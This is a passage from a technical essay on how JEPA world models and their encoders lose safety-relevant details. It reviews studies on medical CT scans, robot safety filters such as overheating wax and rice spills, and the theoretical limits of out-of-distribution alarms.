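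The criterion also suggests a way to protect a detail indirectly. When the researchers added a loss for reconstructing C alone, the probe could read D almost as well as C at the largest loss weight, though they ran each setting only once. Giving C directly to the predictor strengthened D when C was copied to D at least 75% of the time, but weakened it at 60%. It also strengthened A and usually weakened B, and the criterion doesn't explain this difference.

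The experiments support the predicted direction of the effects, but they don't show how large the effects would be in a model the size of V-JEPA 2 trained on natural video. Levy and colleagues leave that question for future work.

### Hazards the reply covers

The reply works best when a warning's effects appear soon and often in something the model already represents. Brake lights are one example, because they help predict how the car in front will move. The rewired warehouse lamp is another, provided the engineers retrain the encoder after the change. The door sign could be a third, because it helps predict the next image if the model receives the robot's actions and has enough examples of the robot driving into closed doors.

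The objective can still leave out other hazards. If a lamp predicts only the forklift and the encoder has dropped the forklift, encoding the lamp does not reduce the loss. The same holds if the forklift starts twenty steps later and nothing in between signals that it will, because the loss compares neighbouring steps. Levy and colleagues point out that a feature may survive at one time step and disappear at another. They mention a JEPA trained on the video game Pong that kept the slowly changing score and suppressed the fast-moving ball.

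Rarity is also a problem here, as it was for the bottleneck. The one-in-a-million smoke adds almost nothing to the quantity that training maximises, so training does almost nothing to make a real encoder learn it.

Most importantly, the criterion counts only relationships that occur in the training data. If a robot has only ever driven at walking pace, a squeaking wheel doesn't predict an accident in that data. When a hazard first arises after a change of speed, load or surroundings, the model keeps a warning sign of it only if that sign is itself predictable or predicts something else. The model might keep the shiny floor because it stays in place, but would probably discard the squeak, which lasts an instant.

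### Harms that somebody has scored

Reward grounding, which uses rewards to shape the latent state, is a more direct repair. In Pendharkar's experiment, it recovered the bit completely without keeping the features that had no effect on the reward.

However, designers may leave rewards out to avoid tying the encoder to one task. Toso and colleagues do this when they use bisimulation to make a JEPA ignore background changes. Their model navigated a simple maze more reliably under changed backgrounds than a comparable JEPA did, with a latent state up to ten times smaller. Without rewards, though, the only bounded solution to the exact distance equation is zero for every pair of situations. Any distinctions must then come from other parts of the training, and the distance itself gives no more weight to a dangerous difference than to a harmless one. The distance of 1.0 that Pendharkar calculates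 between the two values of the random bit comes entirely from the reward term that Toso and colleagues remove.

The finding that labels on 2% of transitions are enough also may not generalize to rare events. In Pendharkar's world, the reward depends on the bit at every step, so every label is informative. Labeling 2% of the 20,000 training transitions gives 400 labels. If a fire follows one observation in a million, 400 randomly chosen labels have a 0.04% chance of including a fire.

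A designer can protect more details by scoring outcomes instead of causes. With a general penalty for damage, such as the one in LeCun's 2022 proposal, the designer doesn't have to anticipate shiny floors. If robots skid and break things during training, the penalty pushes the encoder to keep the floor patch. But reward grounding preserves such details only if someone has decided what counts as damage and made sure the score registers it, and only if the accidents happen in the training data. If the warehouse robot trains only at walking pace, it never skids, so matt and shiny floors bring the same score and the bisimulation distance between them stays at zero.

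## Losses measured in medical images and kitchen robots

Pendharkar's encoders dropped a random bit from images of only 144 pixels. In *The Predictability Bias of Joint-Embedding Predictive Learning in Medical Imaging*, Drexel, Kainz and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar loss in a JEPA they trained on 113,611 hospital scans.

The scans are computed tomography (CT) volumes, three-dimensional X-ray images of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. Anatomy is similar from patient to patient (nearly everyone has a liver in about the same place), but disease is sporadic. If we hide part of a scan, we can usually tell from the rest which organ the hidden part belongs to, but often not whether it contains a tumour.

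The model, TAP-JEPA, divides each scan into cubes 24 millimetres wide. During training, an encoder called the student receives about 16% of the cubes that contain any of the body, and a predictor predicts the latent states of the others. A second encoder, the teacher, computes the states the predictor should match from the whole scan. Its weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

The loss is the average absolute error, which can erase an uncommon finding from the forecast. Suppose a tumour changes one number in the latent state from 0 to 1, and one in ten patients with the same visible anatomy has a tumour in the hidden cube. The forecast that minimizes the average absolute error is the median, 0, which is the same as if no patient had a tumour. Minimizing the squared error would instead give the mean, 0.1.

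TAP-JEPA performs well by the usual standards. In a test on 30 abdominal findings, a classifier attached to its encoder ranked a scan with the finding above a scan without it 87.1% of the time on average. The figure was 86.7% for an encoder trained with radiology reports and 83.8% for another trained on images alone.

### Organs survive prediction better than disease

To find out what prediction preserves, the team froze the model and repeated the masking procedure on 756 abdominal and 887 chest scans that were not in its training data. At each hidden cube, they used linear probes to identify the anatomy or detect disease, first from the teacher's latent state and then from the predictor's forecast of it. In the table, a score of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

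| Scans | Probe's task | Score from teacher | Score from forecast | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | Anatomy | 0.886 | 0.820 | 11.2% |
| Abdomen | Disease | 0.434 | 0.298 | 36.7% |
| Chest | Anatomy | 0.956 | 0.925 | 6.2% |
| Chest | Disease | 0.341 | 0.243 | 31.8% |

The share lost is measured against a baseline probe that received only geometric facts, such as the cube's position and its distance from the nearest visible cube. For abdominal disease this baseline scored 0.064, so the teacher's advantage was 0.370, and the forecast lost 0.136 of it. In both sets of scans, the share lost was about 25 percentage points higher for disease than for anatomy, a difference much too large to be sampling noise. The share lost also varied between diseases, from 22% for pancreatic lesions to 55% for liver lesions.

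The researchers then checked whether forecasts make diseased tissue look healthier. They paired each diseased region with a control region of the same shape in the same organ, hid both, and found the direction in the teacher's latent space that best separates disease from controls. On a scale along this direction where the teacher's encoding of the control is 0 and its encoding of the disease is 100, the forecast for the diseased region was on average 34.7 points closer to the control. The forecast for the control moved only 13.6 points towards the disease.

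Some of this movement is not specific to disease, because forecasts tend to be blander than the truth in every respect. The team measured this general effect by repeating the calculation along thousands of random directions.

| Disease | Disease moves towards control | Control moves towards disease | Total shrinkage of the gap | Average shrinkage in random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver lesions | 54.8% | 17.7% | 72.4% | 55.7% |
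| Ground-glass opacity (hazy lung) | 49.9% | 7.6% | 57.4% | 43.6% |
| Collapsed or consolidated lung | 48.2% | 6.3% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Lung nodules and masses | 26.5% | 17.7% | 44.2% | 42.8% |
| Kidney lesions | 15.4% | 28.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Lung scarring | 13.7% | 4.2% | 17.9% | 35.7% |

The model has a clear specific bias towards predicting health for liver lesions and hazy lung, and a weaker one for collapsed lung. Its predictions preserve kidney lesions and scarring better than an arbitrary feature. The average of 34.7% therefore overstates how much the model singles out disease. But a general loss of detail is as bad for a patient as a specific bias if it hides the same tumour.

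The shrinkage also grew with distance from the visible cubes, as we would expect if the predictor gets all its information from the surroundings. For liver lesions, the shrinkage was 67.4% when the nearest visible cube was less than 24 millimetres away and 83.4% when it was at least 96 millimetres away.

### Where the disease went missing

A probe could still find the disease in the teacher encoder's latent state, so the sensor had captured it and the teacher had preserved it. The measured loss occurs at the prediction stage. Some of it is unavoidable, because no predictor can infer a tumour that has left no trace in the visible cubes. Drexel and colleagues point out that the error also reflects the limited capacity of the student and the predictor, but their tests don't separate the two causes.

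In ordinary use, the encoder receives the whole scan and nobody needs the predictor, so it matters more whether training for prediction damages the encoder. The evidence on this is indirect. The team built classifiers that combine the latent states of all the cubes in a scan, then deleted every cube that overlapped the disease. For four of the seven diseases, this reduced the margin between positive and negative scans by at most 0.45%. The largest reduction was 10.5%, for collapsed lung.

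Those classifiers must have been using something other than the cubes at the site of the disease. For kidney lesions, a separate model given only facts about how the scan was made, such as the scanner and its settings, scored 0.632, while the classifier on the encoder scored 0.584. The encoder's classifier may therefore partly recognise the kind of scan that kidney patients get, which would be little help in a hospital that scans patients differently. But the encoder also mixes information between cubes, so neighbouring cubes may still have contained information about a lesion after the cubes at its site were deleted.

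Another test is closer to the criterion of Levy and colleagues, under which an encoder keeps a detail if it helps to predict the others. The team left a diseased region visible, replaced its latent states with the average for the organ, and measured how much worse the forecasts for nearby cubes became. In the four diseases with a statistically clear difference, the damage was 13% to 27% smaller than when they did the same to a control region. But when they moved the latent states only a quarter or half of the way to the average, the damage was usually larger for the diseased region. This is weak evidence that training puts less pressure on the encoder to keep details of disease.

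Like the bottleneck, this training loss does not account for harm. The paper proves that if doctors changed their minds about which findings are dangerous but the scans stayed the same, the loss and its gradients would not change.

The study's control regions have no annotated disease, but nobody verified that they were healthy. The tests also cover only one trained model, and its task is to fill in hidden parts of a still image. A robot's world model has to predict later events from what it can see, which may be harder or easier.

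### A pan of wax

Experiments with robots can test how missing information affects behaviour. The experiment with overheating wax comes from *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, which Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026. They distinguish an estimation gap, where the latent state doesn't determine whether the situation is already unsafe, from a prediction gap, where the model can recognise a failure that has happened but can't reliably forecast one.

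The wax experiment used a latent safety filter, which lets a robot do its task until the world model forecasts a failure, then switches to a fallback policy. The fallback policy learned entirely from the world model's forecasts, so it could learn to avoid only the failures that the model represented.

In one simulation, a vehicle can overheat on a hot plate. Infrared images show its heat directly, but in colour images an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it has left the plate. A filter trained on both kinds of image drove the vehicle off before it overheated. A filter trained only on colour images kept it on the plate, where it never looked burnt, because the policy had learned to avoid visible signs of overheating rather than overheating itself.

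Accuracy was a poor measure of this problem. A probe on the colour images classified 86% of situations correctly, but the images removed only 18% of the uncertainty about overheating. Most situations were safe, so a probe with little information about overheating could still be right most of the time.

In the physical experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate and could prevent overheating by lifting it. Kim and colleagues trained the world models on 180 recordings and labelled the wax unsafe when its average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. They also used these labels to train the encoder, rewarding it for keeping any sign of overheating in the colour images. Colour images still provided only 0.221 of the possible information about the label, compared with 0.801 for infrared. This strengthens the case that the camera, rather than the encoder, caused the loss.

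The team then ran each filter 20 times.

| Images the robot received | Images the model learned to reconstruct | Pan lifted | Wax brightness when the filter stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour | Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

With the colour-only filter, the robot failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 20 trials, but the 95% confidence interval for the filter's lifting rate, 4% to 39%, doesn't overlap the interval of 80% to 100% for each of the others.

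The third model received only colour images as input, but during training it also had to reconstruct the infrared images. Its filter lifted the pan every time, although the measured information about overheating was only 0.15. The data processing inequality explains the low figure, because no training target can add temperature information to a colour image. The small drop from 0.221 may well be noise, since the 2025 version describes a test set of only four recordings.

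A robot can learn how to respond to heat without being able to measure it. Infrared images in training show that a pan gets hotter on the plate and cools when lifted. A predictor that has learned this will forecast less danger after lifting than after waiting, whatever the current temperature. The fallback policy needs only that comparison to choose the right action, but it also needs the temperature to choose when to act. The third model did worse on timing. It intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the model with an infrared camera, which usually waited until just before the limit.

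The camera can explain the poor timing, but it can't fully explain why the colour-only filter left the pan on the plate. The first and third models received the same kind of image when deployed but had learned to reconstruct different things, so the failure to lift the pan must have come at least partly from training.

It is less clear whether better training improved the latent state or the predictor. The 0.15 figure describes the encoder's output for individual images, but the model's full latent state also includes a memory of earlier images and actions. That memory could record how long the pan had been on the plate, which would be a rough guide to the pan's temperature. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effect of a better state from that of a better predictor.

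### A sensor reading as input and as target

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating them. In its simulated environment, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. The team trained JEPA world models that differed only in which sensor readings they received and which they had to predict. They then tested whether a linear probe could recover each physical quantity from the latent state.

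The table reports stiffness results as R², the share of the variation that the probe explains. A probe that scores 0 does no better than always guessing the average, and one with a negative score does worse.

| Readings received | Readings predicted, besides latent states | R² for stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| Images | None | −0.03 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | None | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.43 |
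| Images, touch, finger motion | Touch, finger motion | 0.50 |

A separate network that learned to estimate stiffness directly from the raw readings reached 0.78, so the sensors supplied the information. A model that received touch readings but didn't have to predict them did no better than one with no touch sensor, while a model that had to predict touch readings without ever receiving them did much better.

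Stiffness barely changes where an object goes, so it hardly affects later images. But it changes the peak force when the finger hits the object, so a model that must predict touch can reduce its loss by representing stiffness. These peaks occur only during contact. Cutting the weight given to those moments from 4 to 1 and then to 0.25 lowered R² from 0.49 to 0.31 and then to 0.10, in one training run each.

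The length of the forecast has a similar effect. An object's velocity makes little difference to the next image but a large difference to the sixteenth. In models that received only images, adding forecasts 4 and 16 steps ahead to the usual one-step forecast raised R² for velocity from 0.30 to 0.64.

Tan and colleagues also trained models on 2,947 recordings of a real robot arm with a force sensor at its wrist. Here they used a probe to read the current force directly from the encoder's output, and tested the probe on unfamiliar tasks.

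| Encoder that receives images, arm position and force | R² for current force |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.91 |
| Trained to predict only latent states | −0.16 |
| Trained to predict latent states, arm position and force | 0.88 |

This is the clearest example here of a loss in the encoder. The observation contained the force, and a probe could read it from an encoder with random weights. Training removed the force information or made it unreadable to the probe. The loss was a little less severe on new recordings of familiar tasks, where R² was 0.14. On a second robot, with one training run per model, a probe could read force on unfamiliar tasks only from the encoder that both received force as input and was trained to predict it. It could not do so from encoders trained to predict force from images alone.

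The paper warns that a weak probe result doesn't prove that information is gone. For example, in recordings with contact, the probe's R² for drag was only 0.12 in the model that received and predicted everything. But when an object was gliding freely, the same model's predicted travel distance fell with drag at almost exactly the correct rate. The predictor was therefore using information about drag that the probe could not fully read.

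Conversely, a model can encode a detail and still get its effect wrong in forecasts. The researchers gave another model extra training targets that made drag almost perfectly readable from its latent state during glides. Yet in its forecasts, objects with more drag travelled further, when they should have travelled less far. A monitor reading the latent state could have warned about drag, but a planner relying on the forecasts would have made mistakes.

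In a related test, the team froze a model's latent state and trained new predictors to forecast the effect of a push. Predictors trained to forecast future latent states had a relative error of 0.34, or 0.33 when also given the object's true mass, drag and stiffness. Predictors trained on the difference the push makes had an error of 0.19 without those values. In that model, the predictor's training target was a bigger obstacle than missing information. Something similar may have happened with the wax, where the colour-only model needed to learn what lifting does.

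PokeWorld is two-dimensional, and the models have only about five million parameters. Larger models may retain more by default. The results still suggest that adding a sensor to a world model may achieve little unless the model is also trained to predict that sensor's readings.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the second kitchen task of Kim and colleagues, a robot tilts an opaque bottle that may or may not contain rice. A colour camera can show rice spilled on the table, but not whether the bottle is full. A second world model receives readings from a touch sensor as well as the camera images.

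On a general test of 16-step forecasts, the two models scored almost equally well on a standard measure of classification (0.988 and 0.991 out of 1). But when their forecasts disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time.

The problem also appeared in 50 trials in which tilting a full bottle caused a spill. For many of the action sequences that caused these spills, the colour-only model was too optimistic, forecasting a lower probability of a spill than the model with touch did. The problem began with the camera, but the predictor seems to have made it worse. A well-calibrated predictor that couldn't tell whether the bottle was full would have forecast a spill about as often as such bottles turned out to be full.

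The researchers used a method called conformal prediction to change the level of predicted risk at which the robot stops, without retraining the models.

1. For each of the 50 spills, take the highest probability of a spill that the model forecast for the actions that caused it.
2. Choose a maximum acceptable rate of missed spills, in this case 12%.
3. Set the threshold so that enough of the 50 probabilities reach it, with a small correction for the limited sample. Here that means 45 of them.
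4. In use, stop the robot whenever the forecast probability reaches the threshold.

The resulting threshold was 24% for the model with touch and 2% for the colour-only model. The team then tested each model on 50 full bottles and 50 empty ones.

| Model | Full bottles poured | Empty bottles poured |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration made the colour-only robot as safe as the robot with touch, but without touch it had to be more cautious. It refused 82% of harmless pours, compared with 40% for the robot with touch. That 82% is close to what we would expect from a model that can't distinguish the bottles at all. Such a model gives full and empty bottles the same forecasts, so a threshold that stops 86% of the full ones will also stop about 86% of the empty ones. The difference between 86% and 82% is only two bottles out of 50.

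This is the same tradeoff as driving slowly on every warehouse floor because the robot cannot tell which ones are shiny. It may be worthwhile when spills do much more harm than delays. But the robot still cannot pour most empty bottles, and a different threshold would reduce refusals only by causing more spills.

### The experimenters knew what to look for

The calibration procedure needed 50 examples of the spills it was meant to prevent, and its guarantee assumes that later spills resemble those examples. An engineer who has not thought of a hazard has no examples of it, and so cannot set a threshold for it.

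The other methods also depend on knowing in advance which details matter. Drexel and colleagues could measure the loss of liver lesions because annotators had already marked them. Kim and colleagues added an infrared camera because they knew that overheating was the danger, and Tan and colleagues knew which force readings to test for. Nobody can train a probe to find a warning sign that hasn't been labelled, so an encoder could lose it without any of these tests detecting the loss.

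The hazards were also not a random sample, because the robot researchers chose tasks in which they could control how much the sensors revealed. Stiffness was an informative test in PokeWorld because it barely affects what the camera sees. We therefore can't use the figures to estimate what share of real hazards depends on details that an encoder drops.

The medical study is a partial exception. TAP-JEPA's encoder learned without any disease labels, yet classifiers could still detect many of the tested diseases from its output. An encoder may well keep details that its training did not specifically target. But the tests covered diseases that medicine already recognises and that radiologists can see in the scans.

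Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that covering every dangerous scenario in training is extremely difficult, and that such filters may miss novel hazards. In a fairer test of unforeseen hazards, one team would train and freeze an encoder, and then a second team that had no part in the training would choose the hazards. Even then, the second team could test only hazards it had thought of.

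## Why an alarm cannot see what the encoder dropped

A designer who cannot list every hazard can add an alarm that reacts to anything unusual. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) gives the usual reason, that nobody can train a robot to recognise every failure it will meet. Such an alarm learns from normal operation, so it needs no examples of accidents. This method is called out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging inputs of a kind absent from the training data. It can work only if the hazard changes the alarm's input.

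### From observation to alarm

An alarm built on a world model typically works like this:

1. The encoder turns the observation into a latent state as usual, and the predictor forecasts the next one.
2. One step later, the alarm measures the distance between this forecast and the latent state that the encoder actually produces.
3. The alarm sounds if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, built such an alarm for a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. They trained the world model only on recordings of normal work, then set the threshold at the 85th percentile of the scores from seven further normal recordings. About 15% of later normal runs should therefore set off the alarm if they resemble the earlier ones. The version based on prediction error flagged 87.5% of failed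 runs on average, and the version based on the model's uncertainty about its forecast flagged 95.1%. Both flagged about 12% of normal runs. These are good results, but the test had only nine failed runs, and in most of them the robot had dropped a cable.

The data processing inequality applies along the whole chain:

I(hazard; alarm) ≤ I(hazard; latent states) ≤ I(hazard; observations)

A better threshold or distance measure can't restore what the encoder removed. But some of that information can still reach the alarm through the robot's actions, if the person choosing them can see more than the encoder keeps. A technician steered the cable robot remotely, and the world model received the technician's commands, so a hazard the technician noticed could affect the alarm without passing through the encoder.

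We can turn the inequality into a limit on the alarm's detection rate. Let P₁ be the distribution of latent states when the hazard is present, and P₀ the distribution when it is absent. If the alarm sounds on a set A of latent states, its detection rate is P₁(A) and its false-alarm rate is P₀(A). The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest gap that any set can produce:

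TV = max [P₁(A) − P₀(A)] = ½ Σ |P₁(z) − P₀(z)|

So the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate cannot exceed TV. If the alarm reads a sequence of latent states, the same limit applies, with TV measured between the distributions of sequences. When the two distributions are identical, TV is zero, and an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 5% of hazards, the same as an alarm that sounds at random 5% of the time.

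The rewired warehouse lamp is on exactly when a forklift is about to start. The 4-bit latent state leaves out the lamp, so each of its 16 codes is as likely when the lamp is on as when it is off. The predictor always gets the aisle and the floor right, and its error is large only when the door sign flips, in 10% of steps. An alarm that sounds on half of those flips has a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 steps, the lamp is on about 500 times, and the alarm sounds about 25 times while the lamp is on and 25 times while it is off. To warn of every forklift start, the alarm would have to sound at every step.

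Weak information about the lamp helps an alarm very little. Suppose the latent state also includes a copy of the lamp's state that is wrong 45% of the time. This copy reads "on" 55% of the time when the lamp is on and 45% of the time when it is off, so TV is 0.10. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit allows a detection rate of up to 15%, but the best alarm reaches only 6.1%, because it can trigger on only one in nine "on" readings without exceeding the 5% rate.

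### Label blindness

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove a related result for detectors that learn without human labels. They assume that the observation consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and that the training task depends only on x₁, while the label that matters for safety depends only on x₂. If the latent state is a minimal sufficient statistic for the training task, it carries no information about x₂ and therefore none about the label, a condition they call label blindness.

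So far, this also follows from Achille and Soatto's limit on nuisances. Yang and colleagues add a lemma about how the training data was selected. If the data includes only some of the labels because the others haven't appeared yet, the distribution of x₁ stays the same, so the missing labels don't lead the encoder to keep x₂. Suppose we train an encoder to predict the obstacle's aisle, using recordings from warehouses with matt floors. The ideal encoder has four codes, one per aisle. According to the theorem, the first shiny floor would get one of these ordinary codes, and no alarm would sound.

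The proof relies on an unstated assumption here. The alarm is guaranteed to fail only if the encoder ignores new values of x₂ as it ignored the old ones. As with the smoky aisle, minimality does not determine how an encoder groups observations that never occur in training. If the encoder gave every shiny floor a fifth code, an alarm that reacted to the unfamiliar code would catch every shiny floor. The lamp example doesn't need this assumption, because the lamp was both on and off during training.

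Independence is also a strong assumption, since the parts of a real image are usually related. To cover weak relationships, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a label Y with n possible values from a latent state Z. If e is the error rate, then

H_b(e) + e log₂(n − 1) ≥ H(Y) − I(Z;Y)

where H_b(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. With seven equally common facial expressions, H(Y) is 2.81 bits. If the latent state carries no information about the expression, the error rate is at least 86%, the same as guessing. With 0.1 bits of information, the minimum falls to about 71%. A small amount of information therefore helps, though the guesses remain poor.

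Fano's inequality is less useful for rare hazards because it counts all errors together. If a hazard occurs once in a million observations and the latent state carries no information about it, an alarm that never sounds achieves the minimum error rate of one in a million. Total variation is a better guide here because it keeps missed hazards separate from false alarms.

### New classes from a familiar dataset

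Standard benchmarks often train a detector on one dataset and test it with images from another, so the detector can succeed by noticing any difference between the two. Yang and colleagues designed a harder test, which they call adjacent out-of-distribution detection. They randomly hold out 25% of the classes in a dataset, train on the rest, and check whether the detector gives the held-out classes higher scores. They argue that nearly all real systems will face such cases, because nobody can collect data from the future. For example, medical images collected today can't include diseases that first appear next year.

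The table gives each detector's AUROC, the percent chance that it scores a random image from a new class higher than a random image from a familiar class. A detector that guesses at random would get 50.

| Detector | Faces (7 expressions) | Cars (196 models) | Food (101 dishes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a classifier trained on labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR-SSD, trained to match altered copies of an image | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
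| RotLoss-KNN, trained to recognise rotations | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Diffusion-MSE, which fills in hidden parts of an image | 55.3 | 51.6 | 52.5 |
| CLIPN-ATD, trained on captioned images from elsewhere | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

On faces, all the self-supervised detectors scored between 46 and 55. CLIPN is a zero-shot method, so it needs no training on the dataset being tested. Its results suggest that detection depends on whether the encoder's original training rewarded keeping the relevant detail. The captions used in that training often named a car's make and model, but pictures captioned "angry", such as one of a fist, often showed no face.

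Even the classifier trained on labels would make a poor alarm. With one kind of error rate held at 5%, the other was 88.2% on faces, compared with 95% for guessing.

However, the same self-supervised methods do very well when the new images are obviously different. A SimCLR detector trained on faces scored 52.0 on new expressions but 99.7 on a collection of everyday photographs that includes aeroplanes and dogs. Its encoder evidently kept information that separates a face from an aeroplane, even though it dropped the expression on a new face. Across three datasets and two such collections, SimCLR's scores ranged from 98.1 to 99.8.

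An alarm can also fail because it makes poor use of information that the encoder kept. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these failures from those caused by missing information. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the latent features of both familiar and new images, although no real alarm could be trained this way. They attribute any error the oracle makes to missing information. On a difficult test, over 5% error remained even for the largest version of DINOv2, an image encoder trained on internet-scale data. This may overstate what is missing, since a nonlinear classifier might use information that the linear one could not.

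Irrelevant features caused much of the remaining error. Keeping only the most useful features improved a standard distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those features required examples of the new images, and the best choice for one kind of image made the detector worse on others. So even if an encoder keeps the features that would reveal an unforeseen hazard, nobody knows which features the alarm should weight most.

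### Training on one kind of image

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) extend the theory in *Domain Feature Collapse* to classifiers trained on a single domain, such as microscope images of colon tissue. Every training image shows tissue, so knowing that never helps to identify the class. They prove that an ideal encoder trained this way drops all the features that mark the domain (I(x_d;Z) = 0) if those features are independent of the ones that determine the class.

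The domain never varies during training, so the gap in the earlier proof is wider here. An ideal encoder could give a handwritten digit the same code as an ordinary tissue image, or a code that no tissue image receives.

The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. The team assembled Domain Bench, a set of 11 narrow datasets that includes butterflies, playing cards, satellite images and kidney tissue. They trained classifiers on two-thirds of the classes in each dataset and tested detectors on the remaining classes and on images from other domains, including digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays. The table gives average AUROC for one type of classifier, excluding a dataset of rocks that the team treated as an outlier.

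| Detector | New class, same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 78.3 | 87.4 |
| Distance in the classifier's latent space | 76.1 | 91.1 |
| Distance in the latent space of unmodified DINOv2 | 65.1 | 99.6 |
| DINOv2 filter, then distance in the classifier's latent space | 75.8 | 99.2 |

These figures don't support total collapse, which would give a score of about 50 for other domains. Another distance measure, which accounts for how the training images spread in the classifier's latent space, scored 94.4. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure mutual information directly, and that a detector may perform badly because it uses available information inefficiently.

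The evidence for a partial loss is better. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the narrow datasets lowered the score for other domains from 99.6 to 91.0 with the same kind of distance measure, and raised the score for new classes from 65.1 to 75.8. Training on a narrow task made the latent space more useful for telling classes apart but less useful for recognising images from other domains.

The repair in the last row of the table uses both latent spaces. A filter first uses an unmodified copy of DINOv2 to measure how far an image is from its nearest neighbours in the training set. It rejects the image if that distance is above the limit that 99% of training images fall within. Images that pass go to a detector that uses the classifier's features. The filter depends on clean training data. In the rock dataset, outliers such as a photograph of a marble countertop raised the limit to about 1.78, compared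 with 0.47 for colon tissue, and the filter missed many foreign images.

This gives the alarm information from the observation that has not passed through the narrow encoder, so the total variation limit now depends on both latent states together. A robot could use the same arrangement. But a broad encoder also discards details, and DINOv2's score of 65.1 on new classes shows that such an encoder can represent fine distinctions within a domain poorly.

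### When the latent state holds more than the minimum

Both theorems assume that training reaches the minimal sufficient statistic, but real encoders often keep more. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) gave a large V-JEPA 2 model four versions of each video, with the original colours, shifted colours, lower brightness or a recoloured object. A linear probe on the latent state identified the version 97.7% of the time, which shows that a model trained to predict latent states can keep a lot of information about appearance. This isn't a strict test of minimality, because each change lasted for the whole clip, so the colour of the visible parts helps to predict the hidden ones.

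The same study shows that a rich latent state does not guarantee a good alarm. In its rendered scenes, a ball fell towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling, so each setting had one possible outcome and one impossible one. The model's prediction error was higher on average when the ball stopped, with or without a platform to stop it. When there was a platform, the model therefore had a lower average error if the ball fell through it, which is impossible, than if the ball stopped.

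A threshold chosen on separate scenes flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform. The reported balanced accuracy of 53.9% implies that the threshold also flagged about 77% of the impossible clips, so its detection rate was only about 8 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate.

Averaging can also hide a hazard. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) notes that the conventional score averages the prediction error over the whole image. If a hazard doubles the error in one of 256 patches, the average typically rises by only 0.4%. The paper also calculates the error for just the region where something impossible happens, but it uses annotations to find that region, and an unforeseen hazard has no annotations.

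Training affects which disturbances stand out. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compares LeWorldModel with Fork-JEPA, a model that learns to compare the effects of different actions. In a simple navigation task, Fork-JEPA's error was 7.5 times as large when the controlled object jumped to a new place as when it changed colour. For LeWorldModel, the ratio was 1.3. A high ratio helps detect impossible motion, but it would be a drawback if the hazard were a warning light changing colour.

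### Detecting the effect instead of the cause

An alarm can still catch a hazard whose cause the encoder dropped if the hazard later disturbs something the encoder kept. In a simulated task, Ward and colleagues trained a world model on normal runs in which a robot pushed a T-shaped block into place. They then halved or removed the friction. The pictures did not show friction directly, but the block moved differently, and the model's uncertainty was generally higher than in normal runs. An alarm could detect a shiny warehouse floor in the same way, once the robot had started to skid.

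When the encoder drops the first sign of a hazard but keeps later ones, the total variation distance between normal and hazardous sequences of latent states is zero at first and grows as the hazard develops. The alarm is useful only if the distance grows early enough for the robot to react. Suppose the warehouse lamp comes on at step 0, the forklift starts moving at step 1 and it crosses the robot's path at step 4. The robot needs three steps to stop. If the encoder keeps the lamp, the robot can stop with one step to spare. If the encoder drops the lamp but keeps moving vehicles, an alarm that sounds immediately at step 1 is just in time, but one that waits for a second large error is too late.

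One run of the cable robot is encouraging. It ended with a dropped cable, but the model's uncertainty rose quickly while the grippers were still visibly holding the cable. The robot had begun to unplug a cable that was already in place, and Ward and colleagues suggest that the model had not seen such movements in normal runs. However, their detection rates don't measure how early the alarm came. They smoothed the scores over a window of 50 and counted a run as detected if its highest smoothed score exceeded the threshold, even if the cable had already fallen by then.

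*FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied timing more directly. It trained a small network to predict whether a run would fail from the internal states of an unchanged robotic world model. On seven simulated tasks, the AUROC was already 75.1 after a quarter of the observation period and rose to about 83.4 by the end. The world model had learned without failure labels, so this is further evidence that latent states contain useful information beyond their training target. However, an early score may partly reflect a difficult starting position rather than a fault that has already begun.

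This alarm also had labelled failures to learn from. On three tasks absent from its training, its AUROC fell to 65.7. It rose to 75.8 only after the network trained on 35 labelled runs of each new task.

A robot can sometimes make a disturbance show up earlier. If the warehouse robot brakes gently at low speed every few metres, a shiny floor will change the robot's motion before it is going fast enough to skid dangerously. The encoder can then drop the floor's appearance and still pass on a warning in time. But the robot cannot use any manoeuvre to find out that a parked forklift is about to start.

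## Which invariances can be safe, and on what assumptions

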